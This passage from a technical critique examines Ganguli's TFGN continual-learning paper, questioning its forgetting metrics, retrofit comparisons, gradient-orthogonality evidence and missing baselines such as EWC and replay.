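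Measured in log perplexity, TFGN lost more than a fifth of what it had learned in the Python phase, while the fine-tuned model lost about a tenth. On prose, which both had learned properly, the two ended with similar perplexities, 35.0 and 36.8. The fine-tuned model had been much worse on prose partway through training, but later training on mathematical web text, which is largely in English, seems to have reversed most of that loss.

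(The 962 comes from the paper's text and matches its BWT. The table in the paper has 1,000, which would make BWT −0.12.)

### Retrofit runs, where TFGN does learn

The lowest figure in Ganguli's main results, a BWT of −0.007, comes from adding TFGN to the pre-trained Llama model. The model's perplexity on Python fell from 16.04 to 11.30 during the Python phase and rose only to 11.45 after mathematics, so it lost about 4% of its gain, measured in log perplexity. Its perplexity on prose went from 11.65 to 11.66. This is a better result than the from-scratch one because the model learned some Python and then retained nearly all of it.

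However, no comparison model started from the same pre-trained weights, as the only Llama baseline started from random ones. Ganguli reports a ratio of about 51 between the two BWT values but warns that the different starting points make the comparison unfair. The summary table in *Catastrophic Forgetting Has an Architectural Solution* (2026), an essay Ganguli published alongside the paper, includes the same ratio, with the same warning in a footnote. A pre-trained model may well forget less than a new one whatever its architecture, so we can't tell from −0.007 how much TFGN contributed.

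The sequence was also easy. Only the mathematics phase could have damaged the model's performance on Python, and it lowered perplexity on mathematics only from 17.82 to 17.71. A phase that changes a model's predictions so little on its own subject is unlikely to do much harm to another.

Ganguli ran proper comparisons for the smaller retrofit model, GPT-2 Medium, over all six domains. Backward transfer (BWT) was −0.135 for TFGN, −0.541 for fine-tuning and −0.393 for LoRA. TFGN learned Python, Chinese and JavaScript to a useful degree in this run. Yet the LoRA model finished with lower perplexity than TFGN on all six domains, despite forgetting about three times as much. LoRA's perplexity was 22.9 on prose, 3.96 on Python and 8.42 on Chinese, compared with 27.5, 4.94 and 13.0 for TFGN.

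LoRA leads on prose, even though prose is what TFGN protects best, because TFGN started from a worse position. After the first phase, the two comparison models had a perplexity of 17.9 on prose and TFGN had 26.3, although all three began with the same pre-trained GPT-2 and trained on the same amount of prose. Adding the overlay seems to have reduced the model's original ability. BWT leaves out this loss because it measures only changes after the first phase, as in the memory-layer experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Ganguli doesn't report the original Llama's perplexity, so it is unknown how much the nine-billion-parameter model lost in the same way.

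### Ganguli's defence of the prose-only first phase

Ganguli acknowledges that TFGN learns new domains less well and attributes this to a deliberately hard test. The first phase contains only prose, so every later domain is unfamiliar and the experiment can show whether a mechanism formed on prose also separates Python from Chinese. This also puts the most strain on the overlay, which has to absorb each new domain on top of frozen layers adapted to prose. Ganguli describes the set-up as close to the most adversarial possible.

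According to the paper, the nine-billion-parameter model with random weights was trained on a billion tokens per phase, about a hundredth of what a model of that size needs. Ganguli expects that a first phase on a mixture of all the domains would close most of the gap, but hasn't tried it.

Part of this is persuasive. Layers that have seen only prose probably lack features that Python needs, and the pre-trained models learned better than the new ones. But the fine-tuned model went through the same prose-only phase, with half as many tokens, and reached 7.90 on Python. The combination of that first phase and freezing held TFGN back, and freezing also helps protect the old domains. Ganguli comes close to saying this, noting that fine-tuning learns more because it can change all the weights in every phase.

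The defence is also weak for the retrofit runs. Ganguli says pre-training narrows the gap in just-learned perplexity to a factor of 1.5 to 2, but for Chinese the perplexities were 13.0 and 4.61, a factor of 2.8.

A mixed first phase would also make the experiment a much weaker test of continual learning, where the hard part is adding something the model has never seen without losing what it has already learned. The model would train on Python, Chinese and the rest together before the sequence began, so later phases would refine what it already knew. That may still be a sensible way to build a product.

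### Could an ordinary model forget this little by learning less?

TFGN forgets less than an ordinary model but also learns less, so the natural comparison is with an ordinary model that has learned the same amount. Simple ways to produce one include lowering the learning rate and training for fewer steps. Ganguli didn't report such a run, and because the hyperparameters are secret, nobody can check whether the baselines used a sensible learning rate.

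Other work suggests that controlling for learning rate could considerably change how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) revisited the common finding that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning. It reproduced the finding when each method used only the learning rate at which it learned best. At lower learning rates, however, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less, and there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

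*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) controlled for the amount learned by training small models, with six million parameters, on English until they reached a set loss, then on Spanish until they reached the same loss. Lower learning rates in the Spanish phase still led to less forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of training steps.

Settings that learn a task about equally well can differ widely in how much forgetting they cause. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), learning rates that scored within three percentage points of the best on a new task caused anything from mild forgetting to a drop of more than 12 points in earlier abilities. A baseline tuned only for the new task may therefore forget far more than it needs to. To address this, Lin and colleagues varied each method's main settings and plotted learning against forgetting. Their sparse updates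 still gave the best trade-off, which is much stronger evidence than one run per method.

None of these studies tested TFGN, and it might pass the same test. Perplexity on prose barely changed in any of its runs, and lowering the learning rate may not preserve prose as well while still letting a model learn usable Python. But Ganguli's own follow-up experiments suggest that the trade-off also occurs within TFGN.

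In those experiments, Ganguli added a self-regulating layer to the smallest model (398 million parameters). The layer scales updates according to signals inside the network and can freeze weights that have settled. The model trained on a billion tokens each of prose, Python and mathematics, and Ganguli reports that forgetting fell by 81% over a series of improvements. The table gives perplexity at the end of the training sequence.

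| Version | Prose | Python | Mathematics | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 36.05 | 13.45 | 46.84 | −0.060 |
| Refined routing | 37.67 | 13.82 | 49.61 | −0.039 |
| Self-regulation without freezing | 36.87 | 14.83 | 50.24 | −0.019 |
| Self-regulation with freezing | 36.55 | 16.24 | 52.16 | −0.011 |

At every step, BWT improved but final perplexity on Python and mathematics got worse. The version with 81% less forgetting ended with a perplexity on Python 21% higher than the early version's. It had learned less Python to begin with, with a perplexity of 15.93 just after the Python phase, compared with 12.04 for the early version. These figures contradict Ganguli's claim that the added layer reduces forgetting without compromising new learning. The early version had the best final perplexity of the four on all three domains.

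### What "99.59% orthogonal" means

Ganguli's main evidence for how TFGN works is a measurement of gradients. For each pair of domains, Ganguli took a batch of text from each, computed the two gradients for the trainable part of the overlay, and measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0 means that the gradients are orthogonal. The paper then converts the cosine to an "orthogonal fraction":

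$$\text{orthogonal fraction} = \sqrt{1-\cos^2}$$

In every TFGN run, Ganguli reports a fraction of at least 99.59%. A fraction of 99.59% corresponds to a cosine of 0.09, but the fraction is high even for gradients that are far from orthogonal. It is still 95% at a cosine of 0.3 and 87% at 0.5.

For vectors with this many entries, 0.09 is a large cosine. Two random vectors with n entries have an average absolute cosine of about

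$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

The 0.09 comes from the GPT-2 Medium retrofit, which has about 101 million trainable parameters after the first phase, or roughly four million in each of its 24 layers. Even within one layer, random vectors would average about 0.0004, roughly 200 times smaller. Gradients aren't random, so TFGN didn't need to match that figure. But the comparison shows that a high orthogonal fraction is easy to get in so many dimensions, and that TFGN's gradients overlap much more than chance would produce.

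The averaging also overstates the result. Under the paper's definition, the fraction should be calculated for each pair of domains and then averaged, but four of the five published values match, to within rounding, the value from applying the formula once to the average cosine. When calculated from the published cosines for each pair, the average fraction is at most 98.7% for the GPT-2 Medium retrofit and 98.0% for the nine-billion-parameter retrofit. In the larger model, Python and JavaScript had a cosine of 0.705, which gives a fraction of 71%. Ganguli presents this overlap as correct behaviour because the two languages are related and training on one helps with the other. That is reasonable, but it also means that TFGN doesn't separate every pair of domains.

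Whether any of this is unusual depends on what ordinary models do, and Ganguli measured none. The paper's reason is that the protection applies only to TFGN's own trainable parameters, so a baseline figure would not be meaningful. Yet any model's gradients have a cosine, and other researchers have measured it:

- *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a language model on several domains by reinforcement learning. Over the full model, the cosine between mathematics and question answering stayed near zero throughout, and performance on mathematics still dropped later. Individual modules did show consistent conflict, which the full-model figure had hidden.
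- *PiKE* (2025) looked at pre-training on several data sets at once. Conflicts were so rare that a method designed to remove them performed about the same as simply mixing the data.
- *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) found a clear conflict in one expert's LoRA adapter, with a cosine of −0.42 between code and a mixture of medical and mathematical text. By Ganguli's formula, even these opposing gradients are 91% orthogonal.
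- *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues from theory that in ordinary fine-tuning, gradients from different tasks share a common direction, so their cosine should stay positive.

Ordinary models can therefore have strongly opposed, nearly orthogonal or aligned gradients, depending on the data and on where the gradients are measured, so a small average cosine doesn't distinguish TFGN from them. Ganguli also reports absolute values, which don't show whether two domains help or hurt each other.

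There is also no comparison between batches from the same domain. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and noise alone pushes cosines towards zero. If two batches of Python also had a cosine of 0.1, a similar figure for Python and prose would mean very little. The cosine of 0.705 between Python and JavaScript suggests that noise doesn't hide all similarity between gradients, at least in that model.

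Orthogonality doesn't predict forgetting within TFGN's results either. The nine-billion-parameter retrofit had a higher average cosine than the from-scratch version (0.074 against 0.043) and far less forgetting. Ganguli also gives both measurements for six versions of the smallest model in the follow-up experiments. The one that forgot least had the highest average cosine, 0.050, and the one that forgot most had the second lowest, 0.014. If separate subspaces were the main source of protection, versions with lower cosines should forget less. A simpler reading is that the versions that forgot less changed less during training.

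Ganguli extends the argument to capacity, estimating that a model of Llama's size could keep tens of thousands of domains separate, based on the number of nearly orthogonal directions in a space. The experiments covered at most six domains. The estimate also has the same weakness as Cheng's for hypernetworks, because what the model learns about all those domains still has to fit in 470 million parameters.

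### The rivals TFGN never met

Ganguli compared TFGN only with fine-tuning and LoRA. He describes but does not test the main remedies in this field, which are elastic weight consolidation (EWC), gradient projection memory (GPM) and replay. In one table, he marks 14 methods, including TFGN, as passing or failing eight requirements, among them at least seven billion parameters, at least four domains, no replay and no penalty. Only TFGN passes all eight.

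Most of these requirements describe a method or the size of an experiment, and none concerns how much a model learned or forgot. Any method that uses replay fails, even if it forgets nothing. TFGN meets all the requirements in the table only by combining separate experiments, because its nine-billion-parameter runs covered three domains and its six-domain runs used models with at most 739 million parameters.

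The paper rules out EWC because it requires too much computation for large models and depends too heavily on task boundaries. EWC does require a lot of computation, but Šliogeris and colleagues, whose study appears in Ganguli's table, ran it on a model with two billion parameters. It would certainly have been possible with the smaller GPT-2 Medium. TFGN itself uses a boundary after the first phase, so EWC could at least have protected prose from that point on.

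Leaving out replay matters more. Ganguli argues that privacy rules and licences often forbid developers to keep old data. That is a good reason to want an alternative to replay, but all six data sets in this experiment are public, so replay could have been tested. Ganguli treats *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* as the state of the art and writes that TFGN's BWT at nine billion parameters is comparable or better without any replay. But the two studies used different data, models and sequence lengths, so the comparison means little. Making old text a quarter of the data in each phase of the GPT-2 runs would have shown how much TFGN loses or gains by doing without replay.

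Every result also comes from a single training run, so the variation in BWT between random seeds is unknown. Ganguli lists repeated runs as future work, along with the mixed first phase, sequences of 20 or more domains and a model with 70 billion parameters. As of early December 2026, TFGN appears to have no independent replication or published critique. An outside group would have to sign the non-disclosure agreement before attempting a replication.
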